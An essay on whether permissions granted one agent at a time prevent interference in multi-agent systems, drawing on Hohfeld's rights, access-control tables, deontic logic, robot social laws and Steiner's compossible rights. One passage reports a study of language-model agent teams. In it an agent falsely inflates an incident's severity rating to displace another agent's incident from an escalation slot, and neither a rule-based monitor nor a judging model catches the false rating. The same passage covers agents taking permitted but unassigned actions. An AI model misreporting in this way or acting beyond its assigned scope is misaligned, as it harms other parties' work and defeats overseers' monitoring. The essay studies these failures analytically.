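# Whether per-agent permissions guarantee non-interference in multi-agent systems

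## Permissions, rights and three meanings of non-interference

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, such as clerks in an office, robots in a warehouse or programs on a server, that choose their own actions in a shared environment. A permission is a rule that allows an agent to take an action. Organisations usually issue permissions one agent at a time, for example by allowing one clerk to approve invoices and one program to restart the database. People who rely on such a system tend to expect that agents which keep to their permissions will also avoid obstructing one another, keep one another's secrets and cause no damage through their combined actions. "Non-interference" is a common name for that expectation, and it is far from obvious that permissions issued agent by agent can secure it.

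Much of the difficulty comes from two ambiguous phrases. Telling someone "you may do this" can give them any of several different things, which lawyers distinguished more than a century ago. "They do not interfere with each other" can also describe several different situations.

### What a right gives its holder

The standard vocabulary comes from the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he objected that judges used the word "right" for four different legal relations and switched between them mid-argument. The definitions and examples below follow *Rights* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

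| Position | Definition | Example | The other party's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | A has a claim that B do something if B has a duty to A to do it | An employee's right to her wages | The employer has a duty to pay |
| Liberty | A is at liberty to do something if A has no duty not to do it | Picking up a shell on the beach | Nobody has a claim that A leave the shell alone |
| Power | A is able to change A's own or someone else's legal or moral position | A ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck | The midshipman is liable to acquire a new duty |
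| Immunity | B is unable to change A's position | A new government cannot dismiss a civil servant | The government lacks the power |

Hohfeld's own word for a liberty was "privilege", though he counted "liberty" as its closest synonym.

Whether a person has a liberty depends only on that person's own duties. Suppose two people walking on the beach see the same shell, and each is at liberty to pick it up. If the faster one takes it, the slower one goes without, and neither has done wrong. The two liberties are consistent, since it can be true that neither person has a duty to leave the shell, even though only one of them can take it.

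Hohfeld made the same point with a shrimp salad. Its owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't agree not to interfere. He violates no right of theirs by eating it, but he also has no grounds for complaint if one of them holds the dish so tightly that he can't reach the food. To be protected, he needs a claim that others not interfere, which somebody has to grant separately. Hohfeld criticized an English judge, Lord Lindley, for overlooking this distinction. Lindley started from a plaintiff's liberty to earn his living by dealing with whoever would deal with him, and inferred a general duty on everyone else not to prevent it. Hohfeld replied that the liberty does not imply the duty, and that whether the law ought to add one is a question of justice and policy, to be argued on its merits.

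A formal version makes the gap easy to see. Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, write $O_{a \to b}$ for "a has a duty towards b that ..." and $E_a\varphi$ for "a sees to it that φ". In this notation a's liberty, as against b, to bring about φ is

$$\neg O_{a \to b}\,\neg E_a\varphi$$

which reads: a has no duty towards b not to see to it that φ. A claim that b not bring about the opposite would be

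$$O_{b \to a}\,\neg E_b\neg\varphi$$

The first formula concerns duties that a owes to b, the second concerns duties that b owes to a, and no axiom of the logic links the two. So even a complete list of the liberties in a society does not entail any protection for anyone.

Some philosophers would object that a right is more than a permission. *Rights* quotes Joseph Raz, who held that a person who says "I have a right to do it" is claiming that someone else has a duty not to interfere, and J. L. Mackie, who held that a right in the most important sense combines a liberty with a claim. The entry suggests reading many such statements as proposals for how to use the word "right". It also notes that a theory on which all rights are claims excludes the rights in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where everyone has an unlimited liberty of self-defence and nobody has a claim against attack. The choice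 of definition matters little for the design of permission systems. A designer who defines a permission to include a claim must still specify who bears the duty and what it requires, because a list of permitted actions does not contain that information.

A better reply is that liberties usually come with claims that protect them. Neither walker may knock the other down to reach the shell, because each holds a claim against assault. But such claims rule out only some kinds of obstruction, and the faster walker may still keep the slower one from getting the shell by taking it first.

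### How software states permissions

Computer systems usually represent permissions as a table. The rows are subjects, meaning the users, programs or agents that act. The columns are objects, such as files, databases or jobs in a queue. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read, write, cancel or delete. When a subject attempts an action, a component called a reference monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the action by a fixed rule.

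An entry in the table resembles a liberty more than a claim. The platform will not stop the action, but the file may be gone when the agent tries to open it, or another agent may have taken the last free machine. Designers can add other positions that an ordinary "write" entry does not provide. A right to edit the table itself works like a power, and a reserved share of a machine's time works somewhat like a claim, since the platform has to keep that share free.

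The main rule of thumb for filling in the table is least privilege, which means giving each subject only the rights its job requires. This limits the damage when a program has a fault or an attacker takes it over. The rule is hard to follow because a job can require more rights than any one task within it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studies this difference in teams of language-model agents. For each agent, the set P contains every action the platform allows, and the set D, a subset of P, contains the actions somebody has actually assigned to it. D is called the agent's delegated scope. For example, an account on a system that builds, tests and releases software may be able to cancel any build, test or release job in the project, while today's ticket covers only one release. Cancelling an unrelated job is then in P but outside D.

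This gap is familiar in human organisations. In Kanchi's example, an engineer with access to the live system restarts another team's service without being asked. No software prevented this, but the engineer has still caused an incident. Hohfeld gives a legal counterpart, in which a landowner promises Y that he will never sell to Z. The landowner keeps the legal power to sell to Z, but as regards Y he is no longer at liberty to use it.

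Kanchi thinks P cannot be shrunk until it equals D, at least at scale, because organisations attach permissions to roles, which change slowly, and hand out tasks that change by the hour. Kanchi bases this argument on how organisations work and does not measure it. A platform that issued new, short-lived credentials with every task would narrow the gap between P and D but add some administrative work.

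Even with the gap closed, an agent could still harm another's work while staying within its own scope. In one of Kanchi's simulated environments, two agents each handle one security incident and compete for an escalation slot. The slot goes to the incident with the highest severity rating, and a higher rating can displace an incident that already holds it. Each agent may rate its own incident, so it can delay the other by overstating the severity, without touching anything outside its scope. Kanchi tested two defences, a fixed-rule reference monitor and a second model that judged each action before it ran, and neither detected the false rating. The queue allows this behaviour by design, so the result shows that harm within delegated scope is possible, but not how common it is. A false rating does seem to break a rule of honesty, even if the software allows it, but a table of subjects and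 objects only contains rules about which incident belongs to whom, not rules about whether reports are true.

### Actions in combination

The rating manoeuvre does damage only because the other agent is competing for the same slot. Describing such cases requires a way to talk about what several agents do together, and the rest of the discussion uses one small example.

Two software agents, A and B, prepare releases for different teams. They share a database with two backup copies, which cost money to store. A may keep or delete the first copy, and B may keep or delete the second. An action profile lists one action for each agent, so there are four profiles: both keep, only A deletes, only B deletes, and both delete. Each profile determines an outcome, here the number of backups left, which is two, one, one and zero respectively.

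A's deletion saves money for A's team but weakens a safeguard that B's team depends on. Economists call this an externality, an effect on others that the actor's own gains and losses do not include. Its size here depends on B. If B keeps the second copy, B's team is only slightly less secure, but if B deletes it too, no backup remains. No inspection of A's action alone could show which of these outcomes would follow.

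### Three meanings of non-interference

The first meaning of non-interference is that all holders of rights can exercise them at once, whatever each chooses to do. Such rights are called compossible, and the political philosopher Hillel Steiner held that any genuine set of rights must pass this test. The deletion rights of A and B are compossible because each of the four profiles can happen.

In computer security, "non-interference" has a narrower technical sense, which goes back to a 1982 definition by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Information-flow non-interference holds when protected inputs make no difference to what an unauthorised observer sees. It concerns what someone can find out, whether or not anyone obstructs anyone else's actions. In the philosophy of rights, Markovich and colleagues similarly treat privacy as an epistemic right in a broad sense, a right one person holds concerning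 what other people know.

In the third sense, non-interference is the absence of joint harms. A joint harm is a harmful outcome of an action profile in which every action was permitted. Hohfeld's scheme is of little help here because his relations hold between one person and another. Markovich and colleagues explain that even an owner's right against the whole world is a series of separate relations, one with each other person. Every duty therefore has a single bearer, and two people can together cause harm without either breaching a duty.

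These properties come apart, and the two agents can show it. Count as harm a missed deadline or a database with no backup.

Suppose first that the test server has one slot at noon and that both agents may book it. If both try, the server gives noon to whichever asked first and offers the other two o'clock. Both releases are due next week, so nobody loses anything by waiting. Both agents book by a fixed timetable, so their bookings reveal nothing confidential. Yet the two permissions are not compossible, because the profile in which both agents take noon cannot be carried out.

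Suppose the server is now large enough for both A and B to test at any hour, and only A is meant to know whether its release repairs a security hole. A is allowed to book an early slot when the repair is urgent, and B is allowed to read the booking calendar. Every permitted action goes through and both releases ship on time, but B can work out from the hour of A's booking whether there is a hole. The leak depends on both permissions, because B would learn nothing if A had to book at a fixed hour or if B could not see the calendar.

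In the remaining case, each agent deletes a backup on the first of the month, regardless of any confidential facts it knows. Both deletions succeed and no secret influences them, but the database is left with no backup.

So none of the three properties follows from the other two. How distinct they are depends on what counts as harm. If losing the noon slot is itself a harm to B, then the first case is also a joint harm, and if A's team is worse off merely because B knows about the hole, so is the second. The stipulation about deadlines and backups rules out these readings, but real organisations seldom define harm so clearly. A claim that a permission system "prevents interference" can therefore be checked only if it specifies which of the three properties it refers to and which harms it covers.

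For agents numbered 1 to n, let $P_i$ be the set of actions permitted to agent i, $a_i$ the action it picks, and S the set of acceptable action profiles $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. For compossibility, S contains the profiles that the agents can carry out together. For joint harm, S contains the profiles whose outcomes harm nobody.

Information flow also fits this form if each "action" is a whole rule, such as "book early if there is a hole and late otherwise", rather than a single booking. No single booking by A is a leak, because a leak is a difference between what B sees when there is a security hole and what B sees when there is none. S then contains the combinations of rules under which B sees the same thing in both cases.

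One unacceptable profile is enough for a negative answer, even if the agents would hardly ever choose it. For the backups the answer is no, on account of a single profile out of four. One can also ask about delegated scope, by putting the smaller set $D_i$ in place of $P_i$. In general:

$$\text{if } a_i \in P_i \text{ for every agent } i, \text{ is } (a_1, \dots, a_n) \in S \text{, whatever the agents pick?}$$

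## When individually permitted actions combine safely

Each agent may pick any action in its permitted set, so the answer is yes exactly when every combination of permitted actions is acceptable. The set of all those combinations is the product of the permitted sets, and the condition reads

$$P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_n \subseteq S$$

If the product of the agents' permitted action sets lies within S, the agents stay in S whichever permitted actions they choose. Otherwise, some profile $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lies in the product but outside S, and the agents can reach it without anyone breaking a rule.

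The condition is demanding because a product that contains two profiles must also contain the profile that combines A's action from one with B's action from the other. Sets of acceptable profiles often lack this property. With the two backups, "only A deletes" and "only B deletes" are both acceptable, but combining A's action from the first with B's action from the second gives "both delete", which is not. So no pair of separate permission lists allows exactly the three acceptable profiles. A designer can keep at most two of the three, by forbidding one of the agents to delete.

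### Two ways to read a pollution permit

An example with amounts shows this more precisely than one with yes-or-no actions. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) describes a city on a river where a company is building a large factory. A small factory upstream can already dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two factories together dump more than 100 grams a day. The city allows the large factory to dump any amount as long as the fish survive. How much may the large factory dump each day?

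That depends on the difference between ensuring an outcome and admitting it. An action ensures an outcome if the outcome follows whatever the other agents do, and admits it if the outcome follows for at least one thing they might do. (A list of what every group can ensure is roughly what social choice theorists call an effectivity function.) Dumping 20 grams ensures that the fish survive, since the total cannot exceed 80. Dumping 60 only admits it, because the fish then survive only if the small factory dumps 40 or less. The limit is 40 grams if the permit covers amounts that ensure survival, and 100 if it covers amounts that admit it.

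Only the limit of 40 grams protects the fish without a further rule for the small factory. Under a limit of 100, the large factory can dump 60 grams while the small one dumps 50, which kills the fish even though both factories are within their permits. An official therefore can't ensure the fish survive by checking only whether they could survive each factory's dumping on its own.

Permissions can also be strong or weak. A strong permission covers every action that fits a description, while a weak permission requires only that some permitted action fits it. In Shi's example of weak permission, a contract requires the factory to dump at least 30 grams. The factory can comply and still ensure that the fish survive, for example by dumping 35. If the contract required at least 50, no permitted amount would ensure survival, though 50 would still admit it. Combining the two distinctions gives four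 forms of permission. In the table, φ stands for "the fish survive", $P_a$ is agent a's permitted set, and $i \rightsquigarrow_a \varphi$ means that a's action i ensures φ.

| Form | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strong permission to ensure, $SE_a\varphi$ | for all i: if $i \rightsquigarrow_a \varphi$, then $i \in P_a$ | Every action that ensures survival is permitted |
| Strong permission to admit, $SA_a\varphi$ | for all i: if not $i \rightsquigarrow_a \neg\varphi$, then $i \in P_a$ | Every action that admits survival is permitted |
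| Weak permission to ensure, $WE_a\varphi$ | for some $i \in P_a$: $i \rightsquigarrow_a \varphi$ | Some permitted action ensures survival |
| Weak permission to admit, $WA_a\varphi$ | for some $i \in P_a$: not $i \rightsquigarrow_a \neg\varphi$ | Some permitted action admits survival |

The model is a set of states. In each state, every agent has some available actions, at least one of them permitted, and every action profile leads to one possible next state, or to several if chance is involved. Agent a's action i ensures φ if φ is true in every next state that can follow a profile in which a does i. With a single agent and no chance, ensuring and admitting are the same, so the four forms reduce to two. With several agents, Shi proves that none of the four can be defined from the other three, so a permission language with only one word for "may" loses distinctions that matter here.

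None of the four formulas is a safety guarantee, though. Read literally, $SE_a\varphi$ requires that amounts up to 40 be permitted but doesn't rule out permitting larger amounts, so a factory with no limit satisfies it. The limit of 40 follows only if "any amount that ensures survival" is read as "only those amounts". The formula for that reading is $\neg WA_a\neg\varphi$, which means that no permitted action of a admits the death of the fish.

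This formula is stricter than the product condition because "whatever the other agents do" includes things they are forbidden to do. Suppose the city limits each factory to 50. The product condition holds because the total never exceeds 100 while both comply. But neither permit alone ensures that the fish survive. The small factory is physically able to dump 60, and if it does while the large one dumps 50, the fish die. If the large factory is held to 40, the fish survive even if the small one ignores its limit. The standard a regulator needs therefore depends on how far it can rely on enforcement.

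Shi's logic also includes what he calls a conflict-preventing rule. In the simplest case, if φ and ψ cannot both be true, then two agents cannot have permitted actions that ensure φ and ψ respectively. The general rule starts from statements that cannot all be true together, $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$ and $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_n$, each belonging to a different agent:

$$WE_{a_1}\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge WE_{a_m}\varphi_m \to SE_{b_1}\psi_1 \vee \dots \vee SE_{b_n}\psi_n$$

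If every agent $a_i$ has a permitted action that ensures $\varphi_i$, then for at least one agent $b_j$, all actions that ensure $\psi_j$ are permitted. Suppose otherwise. Then each $b_j$ has a forbidden action that ensures $\psi_j$. The model requires every profile to lead to some next state, so if all the agents took these actions at once, every $\varphi_i$ and $\psi_j$ would be true in that state, which is impossible.

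The rule is weaker than its name suggests. It limits what individual agents can guarantee, but agents can together cause a harm that none of them could guarantee alone. If each factory may dump 60 grams, neither can guarantee that the fish die, so the rule excludes nothing, and the two can still dump 120 grams between them. The rule also holds for every assignment of permissions, so a designer gains no protection by adopting it. It does constrain how a modeller describes the contest for the noon test slot. "Take the slot" cannot always succeed for both agents, so the action has to be "request the slot".

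A program can check Shi's formulas automatically. The time it needs to find every state in which a formula φ is true is

$$O\big(|\varphi| \cdot (|\text{states}| + |M| + |\Delta|)\big)$$

where |φ| is the length of the formula, |M| the number of entries in the table that links action profiles to next states, and |Δ| the total number of available actions, counted over all agents and states. The cost grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But M contains at least one entry for every profile, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion profiles in a single state. Some harms allow a shortcut. Pollution only gets worse as either factory dumps more, so it is enough to check the one profile in which both are at their limits.

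### What the guarantee costs

We can also use the river example to measure how many safe combinations fixed limits forbid. If the large factory dumps between 0 and 100 grams and the small one between 0 and 60, each pair of amounts is a point in a rectangle with an area of 6,000. The pairs that add up to more than 100 form a right triangle with two sides of 60 and an area of 1,800, so the safe region has an area of 4,200.

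Fixed limits restrict the factories to a smaller rectangle that must fit inside the safe region. Limits of 40 for the large factory and 60 for the small one keep an area of 2,400, or 57 per cent of the safe region, while limits of 50 each keep 2,500, or 60 per cent. No fixed limits do better, because limits of L and 100 − L keep an area of L(100 − L), which is greatest when L is 50. On a day when the large factory wants to dump 70 grams and the small one only 20, both pairs of limits forbid a harmless combination.

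The loss grows quickly with the number of agents. If n factories could each use up the river's whole capacity, the best fixed limits would allow only n!/nⁿ of the safe combinations. That is half for two factories, two ninths for three and about 0.04 per cent for ten. These figures count combinations, so they exaggerate the lost output. Ten factories that all run at their limits of 10 grams still use the full 100. Fixed limits lose a lot of output when demand shifts between factories, so that one needs a lot today and another tomorrow.

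Every pair of limits that adds up to 100 protects the fish, so safety does not determine how to divide the capacity. In each pair, neither limit can rise unless the other falls. The 50–50 split keeps the largest area of permitted pairs, but area is the right measure only if every pair of amounts is equally valuable. If each gram is worth three times as much to the large factory as to the small one, a limit of 100 for the large factory and 0 for the small one allows the most valuable output. The small factory's owners might object that they were there first. A regulator has to settle this on efficiency or fairness, perhaps through prices or tradable limits.

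The two factories can reach every safe pair of amounts, and no unsafe one, if the small factory dumps in the morning, someone measures the amount y, and the large factory is allowed up to 100 − y in the afternoon. The large factory's permission then depends on what the small factory did, so it can't be written as a fixed entry in the large factory's row of a table. Shi's model can express such a rule because permitted sets may vary from state to state and a state can record the amount already dumped. The rule still requires a meter and an order in which the factories act. If both factories read the meter at 40 grams and each then adds 50, each has respected the limit according to its reading, but the river receives 140 grams.

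### Social laws for robots

A designer can easily prevent harm by forbidding everything, but it is harder to keep agents from obstructing one another while leaving each able to do its work. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied this problem for mobile robots that share a building but have different programmers. Using a single programmer for all the robots would be impractical because robots come and go, and negotiating at every encounter could overwhelm them. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed rules fixed in advance, such as "keep to the right", that every programmer obeys and can count on others to obey.

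In their formal model, a social law forbids an action whenever the agent's current state meets a condition the law attaches to that action. Some states are focal, meaning that an agent may want to get from any one of them to any other. A law is useful if, for every pair of focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision but fail this test. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable, but it also removes actions that an agent's own plan may need.

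Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out several traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid. The simplest, for robots that cannot sense each other, requires them all to keep moving along one fixed route that passes through every square and returns to its start. They never collide, because they all advance together and the gaps between them stay the same. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot may have to make almost 10,000 moves to reach the square next to it.

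Another of their laws is for robots that can see one square ahead. The robots travel on a network of one-way roads laid over the grid, give way at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and follow special routes inside the blocks between the roads. If the grid is large and has few robots for its size, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes at most about three times as long. Much of the gain comes from letting a robot's permitted moves depend on where its neighbours are, as the large factory's allowance depended on the meter.

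People devised these laws by hand, but Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find a useful law for any given system. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of states grows. Their proof builds a chain of states, with a few possible actions for moving from each state to the next. Each action works only if the law forbids a particular opposite action. Finding a useful law therefore means choosing which action in each opposed pair to forbid, so that at least one move still works at every step. This is equivalent to satisfiability, a well-known hard problem in logic in which variables must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true member.

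Limiting the number of transitions per state does not make the problem tractable by itself. It becomes tractable if, in addition, the number of focal states is fixed, plans follow a predictable sequence of states, and plans are very short. Dropping any of these three requirements makes it NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable when an agent has a small number of components, such as its location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that designers need to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work, so a slow search may be acceptable.

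A system can have many useful laws, and *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that restricts the agents as little as possible. In the river example, this criterion would rule out limits of 30 and 50 grams, which leave 20 grams of capacity unused. It does not obviously favor either 40–60 or 50–50, since each is looser than the other for one factory and tighter for the other factory.

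This approach works only if agents obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed they would and left open how vulnerable their society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that when agents have different designers, some may find it irrational to follow a given law. A limit of 40 on the large factory works if that factory obeys it, but "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions only if oncoming robots obey it too.

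### Blameless agents and a failing group

A designer could replace lists of actions with an instruction that every agent do whatever is best, given what the others are doing. But the joint result may not be good, even if all the agents are well-meaning and obey. Regan (1980) showed this in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, as a criticism of act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences.

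Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, which produces a value of 6. If either had pushed alone, the value would have been 0, so each did the best he could given what the other did, and both satisfied the theory. They would also have satisfied it if both had pushed, which would have produced 10. The best result is therefore possible when everyone follows the theory, but it isn't guaranteed.

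J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism by arguing that rational agents of goodwill, who know the facts and know that they are both rational, will choose the combination with the highest value. Regan agreed that what the two should do is in some sense obvious, but pointed out that act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious. Under the theory, Whiff should not push if Poof doesn't, whatever the reason, and neither acts wrongly if neither pushes.

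An appeal to symmetry also fails, because the best result can require agents in identical positions to act differently. The argument is that the theory must require the same act of both agents, and that pushing is the better of the two matching options. Regan changed the numbers so that the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Identical behaviour then yields at most 3.

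Regan then proved that no theory of the form "an agent should do the act that ..." can guarantee that the agents who follow it, however many they are, jointly produce the best result possible given what everyone else does. His proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, adds a procedure in which each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then does its part in the best plan for that group. His comparison of the theories ignores any resources the procedure itself uses, an omission he considered only slightly damaging to his case. For software agents that spend resources on every message, the total could be considerable.

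In *Agency and obligation*, the philosopher John Horty (1996) approached individual and group duties with a stricter test of when one agent can be blamed. He based what an agent ought to do on dominance, a notion from the theory of choice under uncertainty. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An agent acts wrongly only by choosing a dominated action. Shi's logic takes permitted actions as given, whereas Horty derives them from a ranking of outcomes.

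For Whiff, pushing is better if Poof pushes and worse if Poof doesn't, so neither action dominates the other and he may do either. The same goes for Poof. Unlike act-utilitarianism, this test doesn't depend on what the other agent actually does, so it produces per-agent permissions. Their product contains all four profiles, so the test excludes even less than act-utilitarianism, which rules out the two profiles worth 0.

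Horty (2001), in *Group Oughts*, applied the same dominance test to groups, whose actions are combinations of their members' actions. For Whiff and Poof as a pair, "both push" dominates everything else, so the pair ought to push. If neither does, the group has failed in its obligation although each member did something permissible. The group's obligation is compatible with the individual permissions here because pushing is also permissible for each agent alone. A review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews highlights a similar result for suitable versions of act- and rule-utilitarianism. Whenever each theory classifies some action as right, some action is right under both.

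*The irreducibility of collective obligations* (Tamminga and Hindriks, 2019) turned this into a general theory in which every action profile is either ideal or not. In one of its examples, Angela and Bob can save a drowning man if both swim or if both take a motorized dinghy, but he drowns if one swims and the other takes the dinghy. Neither choice dominates for either of them. If they choose differently, neither violates an individual obligation, but they fail in an obligation they have as a pair.

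In their logic, a group's obligation to bring something about does not entail that any member has an individual obligation to do so. But if a group has such an obligation, no part of the group has an obligation to prevent the outcome. Groups that overlap without one containing the other can have incompatible obligations. Suppose Angela and Bob can save the man only by swimming together, while Bob and Charlotte can save him only in the dinghy. The first pair's obligation then requires Bob to swim, and the second pair's requires him not to.

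Tamminga and Hindriks bridge the gap with "member obligations". Once Angela and Bob have adopted the plan that both swim, Angela has a duty to swim as a member of the pair, although her individual obligations would have let her take the boat. The plan satisfies the product condition because it reduces each permitted set to a single action, and the only remaining profile is a good one. If the plan instead lists both successful rescues without choosing between them, "both swim" and "both take the boat" do not form a product, and Angela again has to find out which one Bob has in mind.

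## Rights that cannot conflict: Steiner's theory and its critics

The plan for Angela and Bob works by specifying exactly what each of them must do. Hillel Steiner looked for something less restrictive, a set of rights that leaves people free to act as they like but still prevents them from interfering with each other. In his 1977 article *The Structure of a Set of Compossible Rights*, he tried to derive a complete theory of justice from the premises that people have equal fundamental rights and that the holders of a coherent set of rights can all exercise them at once, in whatever way they choose. Steiner (1994) developed the theory at book length in *An Essay on Rights*.

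### From disputes to property

Steiner starts from the observation that people get in each other's way and often can't agree whose purpose matters more. Rights let them settle who should be free to act without resolving that disagreement. Schmidtz (1996), in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*, a long critical review, compares this to the right of way in traffic. A driver who yields at a junction doesn't concede that the other driver's errand is more important, and neither driver has to defend an errand.

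Rights can settle disputes in this way only if they don't contradict each other. If a set of rights implied both that a person may do something and that she may not, the dispute would remain unsettled. Palmer (1995), in *A Review of Hillel Steiner's An Essay on Rights*, quotes Steiner's conclusion that a principle of justice that produces such contradictions "either is unrealizable" or needs to be modified so that people can realize it.

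To find where the contradictions come from, Steiner borrows Jeremy Bentham's distinction between vested and naked liberties. A liberty is vested if other people's duties protect it from interference, and naked otherwise. The two walkers who saw the same shell had naked liberties to pick it up.

Naked liberties cause trouble when a person needs one to do her duty. Suppose two people have each promised to be at an appointment, and there is only one taxi in town. Each is at liberty to take it. Whoever reaches it second breaks a promise, although the first did nothing wrong by taking it.

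Steiner's remedy is to define rights in physical terms. "Giving a speech" is an act-type, a class of many particular acts. Each particular act, or act-token, happens at one time and place and involves particular objects. By Steiner's test, which Dowding and van Hees (2003) quote in *The Construction of Rights*, two actions are incompossible (cannot both occur) if they share a physical component at the same time, even in part, or if one shares a component with something the other requires beforehand.

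Dowding and van Hees use the example of a protest on the pavement at Whitehall in London at 2.15 p.m. Suppose Nadia wants to speak from one paving stone between 2.15 and 2.25, and Tom wants the same stone between 2.20 and 2.30. Their speeches share one component, the stone from 2.20 to 2.25. If both have a right to speak there, and each right puts a duty on everyone else to keep off the stone, then at 2.20 Nadia is permitted to stand on it and also has a duty not to. The contradiction disappears if Nadia has the right to the stone until 2.20 and Tom has it afterwards. If Tom can reach the stone only through a narrow gate, he also needs a right to the gate for a few seconds, or someone else's use of the gate could still conflict with his speech.

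The same reasoning works for any number of people. Let $c(a)$ be the set of components that action a uses, including those of its prerequisites, where each component is a thing or place at a particular time. Let $T_i$ be the set of components to which person i has title. Each person may take an action only if all its components are hers:

$$a \in P_i \text{ only if } c(a) \subseteq T_i$$

If no two people's titles overlap ($T_i \cap T_j = \varnothing$ for every pair), then no two permitted actions of different people share a component. Steiner's theory assumes that actions without shared components never prevent each other. People can therefore carry out any combination of permitted actions, as the product condition for compossibility requires.

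Steiner concludes that all rights are at bottom property rights: titles to physical things, including one's own body, for specified times. He excludes rights to open-ended goals, so a nurse's duty to make a patient comfortable is shorthand for a list of specific services, such as helping him sit up or bringing him a pillow when he asks. A duty to do whatever made him comfortable might require time or equipment that the nurse already owed to someone else.

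### Even if they tried

As Schmidtz explains Steiner's theory, people with compossible rights could not put their rights in each other's way even if they tried. Suppose a signal gives a junction to one road in even minutes and to the other in odd minutes. Even a spiteful driver could not block the other road without using minutes that weren't hers. "All the holders can exercise their rights at once" could also have a weaker meaning, that there is some way for them to do so. Two drivers who may each cross an unmarked junction whenever they like have compossible rights in this weaker sense, because they can slow down and take turns. But they can also arrive together, and then at least one of them has to wait.

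The weak reading requires at least one permitted profile to be acceptable, and the strong reading requires all of them to be. If rights satisfy the strong reading, people can avoid interfering with each other without goodwill or knowledge of what others intend. But such rights can also forbid harmless actions, as a traffic signal does when it makes drivers wait at an empty junction.

Compossibility does not settle who should get what. Steiner imagines a meeting to divide a bundle of apples. He rejects the idea that everyone has title to the whole bundle, since the resulting duties would clash, and concludes that each person has a right to an equal share. He later extends this right to people who arrive after the apples, or the land, have gone to others. Schmidtz points out that the people at the meeting could instead take equal shares and leave nothing for latecomers. Dowding and van Hees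 describe a division in which a dictator assigns every right to herself. Both divisions would be as free of conflict as Steiner's, so the case for equality must rest on something other than compossibility.

### Overlap, precedent and the duty to protect

Steiner holds that separate domains are necessary and sufficient for compossibility. Christmas (2019), in *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights*, accepts that they are sufficient but denies that they are necessary, because two actions can share a component without either preventing the other. For example, two people can listen to the same radio at the same time. If each has a right to do just that, their rights overlap but cannot conflict.

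This works only if the rights are narrow enough. If one listener also had the right to change the station, she could cut off what the other was hearing. A defender of Steiner could say that full ownership, which includes the right to alter or destroy a thing, still has to be exclusive. But Christmas's objection holds for rights to particular uses, and it allows many arrangements that Steiner's condition excludes. These arrangements take more work to verify than separate domains, because someone has to check which permitted uses of a shared thing can go on together instead of only checking boundaries.

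Schmidtz questions whether anyone needs a guarantee in advance that rights will not conflict. Litigants and judges cannot look up the exact physical extent of a right. They propose it once a conflict has arisen, and it is often what they are arguing about. Steiner regards it as a nightmare for an adjudicator to have to define rights after the event. Schmidtz replies that courts do this all the time, through precedent, and that people learn from actual conflicts which of the many possible ones are worth preventing. In the same way, children learn not to lie and add exceptions as they grow up.

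This reply is good when the first conflict does little damage, but poor when that conflict causes harm that no court can undo. If Nadia and Tom quarrel over a paving stone, a court can settle the matter, and the next pair of speakers will know the rule.

Schmidtz also argues that consistency can't be the only aim, because the surest way to avoid conflicting commitments is to have none. He thinks people have good reasons to commit unconditionally to both their family and their country, even though these commitments might one day conflict. Steiner replied in correspondence that anyone who calls a commitment unconditional must already have considered possible conflicts. Schmidtz thinks a person can sincerely make two such commitments without noticing a remote chance that they will conflict.

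Steiner makes a damaging concession about duties to enforce rights. Suppose a police officer can prevent either of two crimes but not both, and nobody can compensate either victim afterwards. Steiner accepts that the officer defaults on one of two duties, and asks whether any theory of justice could do better. Schmidtz answers that perhaps none can, but that compossibility then doesn't guarantee that rights never conflict. Steiner also requires every duty to have separate resources. He could use this requirement to deny that the officer owes both duties, but then one of the victims would have no right to the officer's help.

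Waldron (1989) argues in *Rights in Conflict* that we should expect situations like the officer's. He starts from the interest theory of rights. In *Morality of Freedom*, Raz defines a person as having a right when some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. Waldron argues that on this view a right generates many duties. The interest in not being assaulted, for instance, is a reason for everyone to refrain from assault, for the police to intervene, and for taxpayers to fund the police. Everyone can refrain from assault at once, but duties to intervene or to pay compete for limited time and money, so conflicts are more or less inevitable.

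Waldron adds that there are too many duties for any simple method to resolve the conflicts. Ranking rights by importance would not work, because a more important right can support fairly minor duties, such as filing a report on a past assault, and these needn't take priority over an urgent duty that a lesser right supports.

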